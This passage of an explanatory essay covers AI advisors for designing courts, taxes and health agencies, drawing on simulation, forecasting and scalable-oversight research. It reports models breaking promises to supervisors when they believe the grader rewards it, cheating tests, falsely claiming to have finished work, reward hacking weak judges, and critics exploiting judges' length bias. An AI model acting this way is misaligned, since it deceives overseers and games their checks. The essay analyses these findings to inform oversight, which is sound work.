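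The researchers first tried a much simpler economy, with 100 workers who each make one decision. The economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the best tax in that case, and the planner found nearly the same schedule. In the full simulation, the planner did better than the formula. With four workers, average utility, weighted toward low earners, was over 8% higher than under the formula, and the product of equality and productivity was over 12% higher. With ten workers, the gains were over 2% and 8.6%.

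Those are gains on whichever measure the researchers had chosen, and the choice of measure can change which tax ranks higher. The Saez tax always beat a simplified version of the US federal schedule on weighted utility but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

High earners also learned to game the tax system by shifting income between years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates, and the planner's taxes still came out ahead. But the planner could adapt only to tricks that the simulation allowed, and workers in it could not, for instance, emigrate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same criticism, that the ranking of the taxes assumes people respond only in the ways modeled. Tacchetti and colleagues add that the original study's plan had marginal rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% for people on lower incomes, which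 few governments would consider. Zheng and colleagues themselves wrote that the results were not ready for real-world policy.

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a program to win votes instead of choosing a welfare measure. Groups of four people played an online game for real money. In each round one player received 10 coins and the other three received an equal or smaller amount. Each player decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a redistribution rule shared it out. After ten rounds under each of two rules, the players voted for the one they wanted to play again.

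Training the program on live players would have taken too long and cost too much, so the researchers trained neural networks to play and vote as earlier human players had, and then trained the program on these simulated players. The resulting rule rewards players for the share of their own coins that they contribute, which favors poorer players, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins.

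The AI-designed rule won 66.2% of new human players' votes against equal shares and 60.8% against a rule that returns money in proportion to each contribution. It won 54.5% overall against the strongest rival, which also rewards contributions relative to each player's means, but had no reliable advantage in the most unequal groups.

A second version of the program was trained the same way, except that the simulated players were perfectly rational and cared only about their own winnings. When players started out unequal, it learned to pay mostly the three poorer ones, who had three of the four votes. When real people played under this rule, the richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost out. Across all groups, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on imitations of human players. Both versions had the same objective, so the difference came from relying on a false assumption about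 how people behave, the kind of dependence that Wilson warned about.

Votes were also a fairly good proxy in this game, because each player had spent ten rounds under both rules before choosing. Voters choosing between two constitutions can't first live under each for thirty years. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could let a majority override a minority, and they present it as a way to research rules rather than a case for government by AI.

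### What followed in 2025 and 2026

The next experiment, from largely the same group, dropped votes as the objective. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to maximize the total that players took home from a shared pool, which could run dry if they paid too little back. People earned about 150% more, and shared the money more equally, under this planner than under the best of three handmade rules. The researchers then studied the planner's behaviour and wrote a simple rule to imitate it. While the pool is low, this rule gives players money almost in proportion to what they last paid back, and it moves to equal shares only when the pool is nearly full.

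In a final comparison, a retrained planner produced more money in total than the simple rule, but players preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer. The total left out something players cared about, most likely the greater equality under the simple rule. The comparison slightly favored the simple rule, because players read an explanation of how it worked but were told only the planner's objective. However, anyone who adopts a rule made by a neural network will have trouble explaining it. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) continues this work by distilling a learned allocation policy into rules that people can read.

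Other researchers replaced the planner, and sometimes the public, with language models. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 play both the planner and the 100 workers it taxed, whose backgrounds were based on US census data. The planner's taxes raised simulated welfare by 93% over the US federal schedule, while a plain search through variations on those taxes raised it by 114%. *TaxAgent* (2025), by contrast, reports that its language-model planner beat the Saez tax in a different simulated economy.

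Some of the 93% gain may come from the simulated workers liking their taxes rather than having more money or leisure. In that experiment, the model playing each worker also judged whether the worker was satisfied with the taxes, and the researchers set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that taxes one bracket out of line would halve a worker's utility for the year. In another run, three workers elected their own planner. Two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

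If a designer tests rules on simulated people, the simulation has to correctly predict how behavior changes when the rules change. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models on classic experiments with known human results. In a common-fund game, eight of eleven models contributed close to what people did in the first round, but no model matched people's contributions at the end.

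Another test changed the incentives in a bargaining game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Refusing normally leaves both with nothing. In the altered version, refusing gave the responder 40 points, so a responder should have refused any lower offer. Only one model moved the lowest offer it would accept to the right level, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the best current ones may do better.

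*Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that changing only the rules altered simulated outcomes about as much as large differences between model families did. Simulated people react to institutions, but testing the same rule on a different model family could change the result about as much as changing the rule would. The imitation players in the 2025 pool experiment were much more reliable and predicted how people would respond even to a rule missing from their training data. But they had learned from hundreds of games of the same kind, and no such record exists for constitutional courts.

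### Approval as a proxy

Developers train AI advisors on human approval, which is itself a proxy because raters can reward only what they notice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length to illustrate the causal form of Goodhart's law. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favor length, and further training then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, an advisor asked to design a court might write a memo that cites more countries and lists more safeguards without giving better advice.

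A model may also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and supplying it. This is hard to detect, because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, addressed this problem by changing what models believed about the grader.

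Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish it only by breaking the promise.

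The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the model's belief about what the grader rewarded therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. On coding style, the late version also followed the grader's presumed preferences more than the early version did, though the increase was small or uncertain on some tasks.

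These results apply only indirectly to advice about courts, because the grader in the invented documents was an automated judge of code rather than a human rater, and the models had received no safety training. The study shows that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it predicts the grader will reward, but not that any released advisor tells raters what they want to hear. This dependence works out well only if the grader can recognize good work. Tests can often identify good code, but a model of this kind advising on a court would tend to recommend whatever design looks best to a rater, even if reviewers miss its flaws.

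### Testing the remedies

Human designers also optimize for proxies. The government of the United Arab Emirates, for example, set the target of issuing laws up to 70% faster. But people usually optimize less effectively than AI. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players for about an hour to redistribute the money themselves and paid them £2 for every vote they won. When new players compared these human referees with the program's rule, 63.3% chose the program. This result favors using the program if votes are a good proxy, but if the proxy is bad, the humans' weaker optimization does less damage.

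The table applies this to the earlier calculation and shows the expected true value of the chosen design under five ways of choosing. A human consultant might compare ten designs, while an AI advisor might compare ten thousand.

| How the assembly chooses | If all errors are ordinary | If one design in 100 has a huge error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate among 10 designs | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Highest estimate among 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
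| Highest estimate among 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Among 10,000, each with two independent estimates, the design whose lower estimate is highest | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| At random from the top tenth of 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The AI advisor is much better than the consultant if all errors are ordinary, but much worse if a few are huge. So we can't tell whether it is safe to let an AI optimize a proxy just from the fact that people do too.

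Using several metrics helps more when their errors are independent. Suppose the assembly averages four measures of each design, say waiting times, readmissions, survival and patient surveys, each with an error as large as before. The best of 100 designs then has an expected true value of 2.2 instead of 1.8. But if one central office compiles all four from the same records, their errors will overlap. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the expected value is only 2.0. Gaming can also distort several measures at once. A manager who keeps patients off the list improves the waiting times and, if the agency surveys only listed patients, probably the survey results too. Somebody also still has to decide how much each measure counts, and different weights could reverse the ranking of the Saez and US federal taxes.

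Robust objectives are meant to protect against false beliefs by favoring a design that does tolerably well under several of them. If the region doesn't know whether the ferry company's value lies between 0 and 100 or between 0 and 40, it can set a price of 20, which brings in at least 10 on average in either case. But if the wider range is right, the region earns 16 instead of a possible 25. The fourth row of the table applies the same idea to two estimates and does very well, because a design can win undeservedly only if both estimates contain huge errors. This depends heavily on the estimates being independent. Two simulations that rest on the same assumptions, or two language models trained on much the same text, could both be wrong about the same design, and the result would fall back toward 0.25.

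An advantage of weaker optimization is that it doesn't require a second opinion. *Embedded Agency* notes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, while optimizing too hard produces outputs outside the typical range. Choosing at random from the top tenth gives 1.2 in both columns. That is nearly five times as good as taking the highest estimate when a few errors are huge, but less than half as good when none are. An assembly would also struggle to explain to voters why it had adopted a design ranked below hundreds of others.

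Economic pressure may also work against such restraint. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue from a theoretical model that the cost of AI work is falling much faster than the cost of having humans check it. In their model, each user then gains from deploying unchecked work, even if it satisfies the measurable proxies but violates what people intended. An assembly with one year to design three institutions would feel some of the same pressure, because a weaker search lowers the score it can announce now, and any benefit may not show for years.

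## Can anyone check a claim about how an institution will work decades from now?

Suppose the advisor tells the region's assembly that a mixed nominating commission will keep the constitutional court independent of the government for thirty years. The most direct way to check is to set up the commission and wait, but then the region discovers a mistake only after living with the consequences. Even if the court stays independent, the commission may not be the reason.

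Checking a claim also requires deciding what would make it wrong. A claim that a court will be "independent" could mean that the court sometimes rules against the government, that the government obeys those rulings, or that judges serve out their terms. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that they were often worded too imprecisely to score. Even a precise forecast cannot be checked if nobody reliably measures the relevant quantity any more. This is a particular problem for courts, because a government that has captured a court may also influence the official statistics about it.

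Even with a clear definition, no one can observe how the region would have fared over the same thirty years if the assembly had elected its judges. A neighbor that elects its judges is a poor substitute, because it differs from the region in too many other ways.

### How many courts it would take

Say the advisor makes a more exact claim, that a commission lowers the chance of the court failing from 3% a year to 2%. Over thirty years, that one-point difference would lower the chance of failure from about 60% to about 45%. Researchers could test the claim by counting failures per state-year (one state observed for one year) among existing courts with and without commissions.

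By the usual standards, a test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting the difference if it is real. For two yearly failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of state-years needed under each design is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% standard. With failure rates of 2% and 3%, researchers would need about 3,800 state-years under each design, and could expect 76 failures under the better design and 114 under the worse one. The table also shows what happens if the worse design is much worse. The last column assumes a federation of fifty states, with half using each design.

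| Yearly failure rates compared | Chance of failure within thirty years | State-years needed under each design | Years of watching fifty states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 3% | 45% and 60% | 3,800 | 153 |
| 2% and 4% | 45% and 71% | 1,140 | 46 |
| 2% and 6% | 45% and 84% | 370 | 15 |

Historical evidence can show fairly quickly that a design is terrible, but it is harder to use for telling a good design from a mediocre one. Serious advisors will mostly choose among designs that are not terrible.

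A small study can also mislead. If researchers find ten comparable regions with each design and thirty years of records for each region, they have 300 region-years per design and only about a 12% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 3%. If they do get a significant result, it will show a gap of at least 2.5 percentage points, which is two and a half times the real one.

The formula also assumes that each state-year is a separate trial, but countries copy their neighbors' constitutions and go through the same wars and recessions. If countries with the same design come in groups of ten neighbors, whose failures in any given year have a correlation of 0.1, the number of state-years required nearly doubles, to about 7,300.

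### When the reason for a reform also affects the result

More data doesn't help if countries adopt a design for reasons that also protect their courts. Suppose commissions have no effect and, to use invented numbers, 1% of courts fail each year where parties regularly alternate in power and 4% where one party dominates. A party that expects to lose the next election has a good reason to want independent judges, so suppose also that 80% of countries with commissions have alternating parties, compared with 40% of other countries. Then 1.6% of courts with commissions will fail each year, compared with 2.8% of other courts. A large enough study would find, with high confidence, that courts with commissions fail over 40% less often.

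Researchers can correct for party competition if they think of it and can measure it, but not for a cause that nobody recorded, such as how willing a country's lawyers are to defend a judge the government attacks.

Timing creates a similar problem, because major constitutional changes tend to follow crises. A country that rewrites its constitution after its worst decade in a century will probably do better in the next decade, whatever the new constitution contains.

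Comparisons are more trustworthy when something unrelated to a place's prospects decides which rule it gets. A national law might require a different form of council in towns above 10,000 people, which lets researchers compare towns just above the line with towns just below it. Or a reform might reach provinces in an order drawn by lot. Such situations arise fairly often for towns and agencies, but hardly ever for constitutional courts. The results also apply most directly to the places compared, and the region may differ from them.

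The history of other countries is more useful for finding out how a design can fail than for estimating how often it will. If nominating commissions in three countries left seats empty for a year because their members could not agree, the region's drafters know this can happen and can check what their own text provides for in that case, without having to estimate how likely it is.

### An argument from AI safety research

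Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. One leading plan is to have AI agents do more and more of this research. For each new model, the agents would ultimately produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model is covertly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

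Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. People can still judge the results of some fuzzy tasks well. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though nobody can define exactly what makes it show one. Hard-to-supervise tasks are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon it.

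A safety assessment involves at least two tasks that are hard to supervise. Researchers can't safely test a dangerous model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they run substitutes, such as honesty tests, and have to judge how much they can learn from the results. They then have to combine many results into one probability.

Training makes errors in these tasks harder to find. If developers reward an agent for work that reviewers approve of, and reviewers can't reliably recognize correct work, training removes only the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. Bowkis and colleagues add that an AI's mistakes may not resemble the human mistakes reviewers are used to, that agents produce so much work that people will hurry through it, and that some arguments may become too difficult for any person to follow.

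The combined assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Their example is ten papers that all indicate a model is safe but depend on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose an advisor on the design of a court cites ten studies, each of which was twice as likely to favor commissions if they work as if they don't. An assembly that starts out undecided and treats the studies as independent will reach odds of 1,024 to 1 that commissions work. If all ten reanalyze the same ratings of judicial independence, they may be worth little more than one study, which would justify odds of 2 to 1.

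In most fields, later work exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake. The agents would have to get the hard-to-supervise tasks right the first time, which would require either skills that carry over from easier tasks or better oversight, such as debates between AI systems.

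This argument is mostly about future systems, though it draws on some current behavior. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

### Does the argument apply to courts and health agencies?

Institutional design is clearly hard to supervise. There are no agreed criteria for choosing how to appoint judges, and Williamson thought that even specialists were very ignorant about institutions. Designing a court is also less purely factual than finding out whether a model has hidden goals, since the region's citizens can reasonably disagree about how independent a court should be from the people they elect. Still, a lawyer can check whether the draft conflicts with existing law, and an accountant can check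 whether the revenue formula pays out more than the region collects.

Errors may collect where reviewers don't look, but this is less certain. Developers probably train few models specifically on court designs, so any effect would come from a general tendency to write what raters like. The study by Højmark and colleagues gives some reason to expect such a tendency, since one model became much more sensitive during training to what it believed its grader rewarded. But legislation also has hostile readers. A town that stands to lose money will search the revenue law for faults, and so will the opposition. They are good at finding provisions that would hurt them soon, but they have much less reason to look for a flaw that would hurt everyone moderately in twenty years.

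Correlated evidence may be an even bigger problem for institutions than for alignment. The world has only about 200 countries, so studies of constitutions keep using the same cases. If the assembly asks a second AI system to check the first, both may have learned from the same articles about those cases.

The worry about arguments that nobody can follow is less convincing here, because a constitution has to work through judges, officials and voters who understand it, and an assembly can refuse any design that its advisor can't explain. The prediction that the design will work might still come from a simulation nobody understands, but the assembly can at least read the rules.

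The lack of safe feedback matters most for the court. The region can close local health boards that do badly in a trial, and it can amend the revenue law. But the court's capture might go unnoticed for fifteen years, and the court could then strike down the law meant to repair it. Even so, countries have replaced bad courts, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry about a mistake that might not allow a second attempt. Their argument therefore gives the assembly good reason to distrust a confident assessment of the court, but much less reason to refuse advice on the health agency.

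### Forecasting records

The assembly could check how well the advisor has predicted other things, instead of waiting thirty years. AI systems now have impressive records on short-range questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, far too little to rule out chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots together.

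Other comparisons point the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a change of mind. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he now thinks they are close. (He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.)

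These contests ask about events weeks or months away, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Evidence on predictions over decades is very scarce, because someone has to collect the forecasts and then wait. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Specialists and well-informed generalists estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change.

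The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is no real difference. Both groups did better on borders than a formula given the actual rate of border changes but not which borders would change.

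People can have some skill at 25-year political forecasts, but a specialist's credentials don't guarantee it. The evidence is thin, with only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Five of the 42 nuclear questions with a 25-year horizon ended in a new declared nuclear power, and those five involved just three countries because the researchers had asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid.

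One result supports judging advisors by their accuracy on short-range forecasts. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew two and a half times as fast on borders, where specialists had no advantage, as on nuclear weapons, where they did. If that pattern is general, an advisor that does well on five-year questions about courts will probably lose accuracy more slowly than one that doesn't. But two subjects are far too few to establish the pattern, and developers replace their models so often that no advisor will still be in use when its 25-year forecasts can be checked.

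The assembly could still ask its advisor for predictions that can be checked within a few years, such as how often the commission will miss its deadline for filling a vacancy. If these turned out to be wrong, the assembly would have an early warning that the advisor's longer-term predictions may also be unreliable. If they were right, the assembly would have more reason to trust the advisor about vacancies, but less reason to trust its prediction about whether the government will obey the court in 2056, which is a different kind of question.

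A forecasting record also covers only the designs that were adopted, however long it runs. The assembly needs to know what will happen if it creates a commission and what will happen if it lets legislators elect the judges. Once it chooses the commission, nobody can check the forecast about election by legislators. An advisor could predict the results of every adopted design perfectly and still not know whether another design would have done better.

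### A parliament of language models

A simulation can run both designs. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) built a miniature state out of 17 AI agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media outlet and a mediator. Each political agent had a detailed life story with traumas, fears and a hidden agenda. One might, for example, be the child of political prisoners. The agents debated and legislated for ten sessions. They faced a 40% budget shortfall in the fourth session, and a water shortage and rumors of corruption in the ninth.

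The researchers could vary the voting system, the constitution and the style of debate. They reported three combinations, all with first-past-the-post elections. The first had a minimal charter and free debate. The second replaced the minimal charter with one instructing legislators and the executive to put public welfare first and include minorities. The third also had the AI mediator steer the debate toward compromise. An index of power-seeking fell from 1.85 in the first combination to 0.92 in the second and 0.45 in the third. The average number of policies enacted rose from two to six to nine, and a measure of citizens' welfare rose from −0.21 to 0.18.

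This is weaker evidence for detailed charters and mediators than an assembly might think, because the charter's effect may simply reflect language models' tendency to follow their prompts. The researchers put the charter's principles directly into the agents' prompts, then measured power-seeking with a program that searched speeches and bills for suspicious language, such as a proposal to ban the minority party from a debate. Models told to respect minorities would produce less of that language, but a human prime minister who swears to uphold a charter may still look for ways around it.

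Srinivasan and Patapati point out that the index is a rule-based proxy, that they ran each combination only a few times, and that their characters are simplifications. None of the three published combinations includes the mediator without the stronger charter, so they can't show whether mediation would help under weak rules, and none tests proportional representation.

A simulation like this shows what language models write when they play politicians under certain rules. Their output has some connection to real politics, because the models learned from what people have written about it. To find out how close the connection is, researchers need to compare the output with what people actually did. Bin Tareaf did this with classic experiments, and no model matched how much people were still giving at the end of a common-fund game. If models have trouble with the last rounds of a short game,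 there's little reason to trust their predictions about a court's thirtieth year, which can't be checked against any human result.

Simulations could still help drafters find loopholes. If a simulated government paralyzes the commission by refusing to appoint its share of the members, the drafters can check whether their text would let a real government do the same. If it would, the loophole is real, however unrealistic the simulated agents are. A run that finds no loopholes is much weaker evidence that none exist, because the agents may have missed one that a real politician would find.

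### Lighter tests of judgment

Optimists about AI judgment reply that this standard is too strict. Nobody can prove that software is elegant or will be easy to maintain, yet models have become better at writing software with these qualities. Human strategists are also hard to verify, but people can still tell better ones from worse ones. On this view, developers can test an advisor by checking its arguments for consistency and its factual claims for accuracy, having it play complex strategy games, or asking it to predict what a given expert would conclude after long reflection. They can also demand a detailed justification whenever it says something surprising.

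These tests are easy to run, and an assembly should use them. They can expose an advisor that contradicts itself about deadlock or invents a foreign precedent, without a thirty-year wait. But each test leaves out part of the problem. Consistent arguments can start from a false premise. Unlike an institution, a strategy game has fixed rules and ends with a winner. An advisor that perfectly predicts experts' judgments will repeat any mistakes they share. Programmers find out within months whether code is hard to maintain, but an institution's flaws may take decades to appear.

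In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer (2025) proposes that developers give a model research questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrollment. The graders would reward the model for how it updates its beliefs and identifies uncertainties, so they wouldn't need to know the answers. To test this method, developers could leave everything after 2020 out of the training data and check whether the model forecasts later events better than people do.

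Testing a model's predictions about past institutions requires leaving later data out of its training. An ordinary language model asked how a constitution from the 1990s would turn out may simply reproduce the outcome from its training data. A model trained on no text written after 1990 would have to predict the outcome, and researchers could compare its predictions with what happened over the next three decades. They would still have few cases to study and no record of how alternative designs would have worked, and results from a model trained on so much less text might not apply to the advisor the assembly actually uses.

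Clymer concedes that the proposal fails if the model is secretly trying to win approval, and that it depends on good habits carrying over from questions people can grade to questions they can't. Critics who replied to the post particularly doubted that the habits would carry over. One said the concern is work with faults subtle enough to make it hard to tell from good work, rather than work that is obviously bad. Another argued that a model may be able to tell whether people can evaluate its answer, in which case its behavior on questions they can grade is poor evidence of its behavior on questions they can't.

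Whether skills do carry over is partly an empirical question. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are writing about AI research, and their main evidence is an experiment that all three helped run, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The experiment gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the results as they would a conference submission and clearly rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

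The agents tested ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive results as findings, weaknesses also found in bad policy reports. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. An AI advisor that did the same when designing a court would give the assembly a flawed design with a long list of caveats.

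Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew they were grading an AI's work. The agents in both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since surpassed, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with stronger models. The failures were also obvious to experts, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry more about failures that aren't. Better models could fix these failures, or they could produce work whose faults are harder to see. The acceptance rate could rise in either case, so it would be hard to tell from the rate alone which had happened.

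The method would suit institutional advice. A government could ask an AI advisor the question an expert commission is studying, before the commission publishes its report, and then have the commissioners grade the advisor's answer. This would take months rather than decades. But it would compare the advisor only with expert opinion, because the commissioners don't know how a court they design will work in thirty years either.

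## Can oversight methods make uncheckable advice reliable?

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise a more capable AI system. Its methods are for overseers who could not have produced the answer themselves and cannot look it up. In the region, the overseer is the assembly, which has to decide whether to accept the advisor's recommendation that a mixed commission nominate the constitutional judges.

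Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports an encouraging early experiment in which people who discussed hard questions with an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than people working unaided. The researchers could measure the improvement because they had an answer key. Most later experiments have used one too, so they show how well a method works on questions that somebody can already answer. Whether a method would also work on the court depends on which features of those questions made it succeed.

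### Breaking the question into smaller ones

Decomposition tries to replace a question that is too hard to judge with several easier ones. The claim that a mixed commission will keep the court independent depends, among other things, on what happens under the draft if the commission ties, whether similar commissions elsewhere left seats empty, whether judges chosen this way will rule against the parties that chose them, and whether a future government will obey those rulings. A lawyer can answer the question about ties by reading the draft, and a researcher can look up the vacancies. The other two questions are about as hard to judge as the original claim. Decomposition shows the assembly which parts of the recommendation it can't check, but the assembly still has to take those parts on trust.

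Someone also has to combine the answers to the separate parts. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Suppose, for example, that the case for the commission has twenty steps and a different person checks each one. Each checker wrongly objects to a sound step 10% of the time and catches a bad step 70% of the time. If the assembly accepts the argument only when nobody objects, it will reject most arguments, accepting a completely sound one just 12% of the time and one with a single bad step 4% of the time. If it tolerates up to four objections, it will accept the sound argument 96% of the time and the flawed one 91% of the time, so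 its decision will hardly distinguish between them.

In an essay on using AI for alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that splitting an evaluation into small tasks helps much when the checkers lack the relevant understanding. For example, a huge team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate a new piece of string theory this way, even with AI systems debating the relevant considerations for them.

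### Asking a second model to find faults

In AI critique, a second model looks for faults in the recommendation, and a person then reads both the recommendation and the critique. It works because confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it. Zhang and colleagues cite research from 2022 which found that critiques written by models helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed.

If a critic points out that the draft requires seven of the commission's nine members to be present, so any three can block every nomination by not attending, the assembly's lawyer can confirm this in a minute without trusting the critic. But if the critic objects that such commissions tend to drift toward the governing party after a decade, the assembly can't check that objection any more easily than it could check the original recommendation.

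Developers can also use critics during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge that set its rewards. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. They then added a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers.

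The gain in peak accuracy was small, but accuracy also held up as training continued. This stability matters more in practice, because developers without correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

In early runs, however, the critic's critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer solved this but kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. The limit leaves enough room for the objection about three absent members, but perhaps not for an explanation of how party competition might gradually undermine the commission.

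Whoever receives the critique also has to act on it, which the research agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues mostly failed to do.

### One advocate or two

In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge questions the model. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before the judge and attack each other's claims. Debate's proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that the honest side usually wins.

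Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, first tested debate with people arguing both sides, many of them from New York University's debate team. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The debaters had the full text and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right one of two answers 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argued for an assigned answer that had a 50% chance of being wrong.

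In 52% of the consultancy errors, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skillful consultant would presumably obscure it better. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skillful debater would do less often. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, however, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from models on the same kind of question. The table shows how often judges who hadn't read the story chose the right answer.

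| Help for the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 78% | 54% |
| Two models debating | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

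These results depended heavily on the story being hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science, with models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge had all the text the debaters had, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

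Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. This is closer to how an ordinary AI advisor works, since nobody assigns it a conclusion. Judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In a debate where one side chose its answer, judges were much better at noticing when it had chosen wrongly, though they also rejected right answers slightly more often.

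Part of the court question resembles the hidden story in the debate experiments. The advisor has processed far more about foreign courts than any assembly member has read, and an opposing model could quote a constitution or court ruling that the advisor left out. The assembly should probably insist on verified quotations in any such debate. But neither debater knows what will happen in the region, so neither can quote a passage that settles whether the court will stay independent. The questions in the experiments also always had one right answer, whereas the assembly may be choosing between two defensible designs.

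### Newer tests of debate

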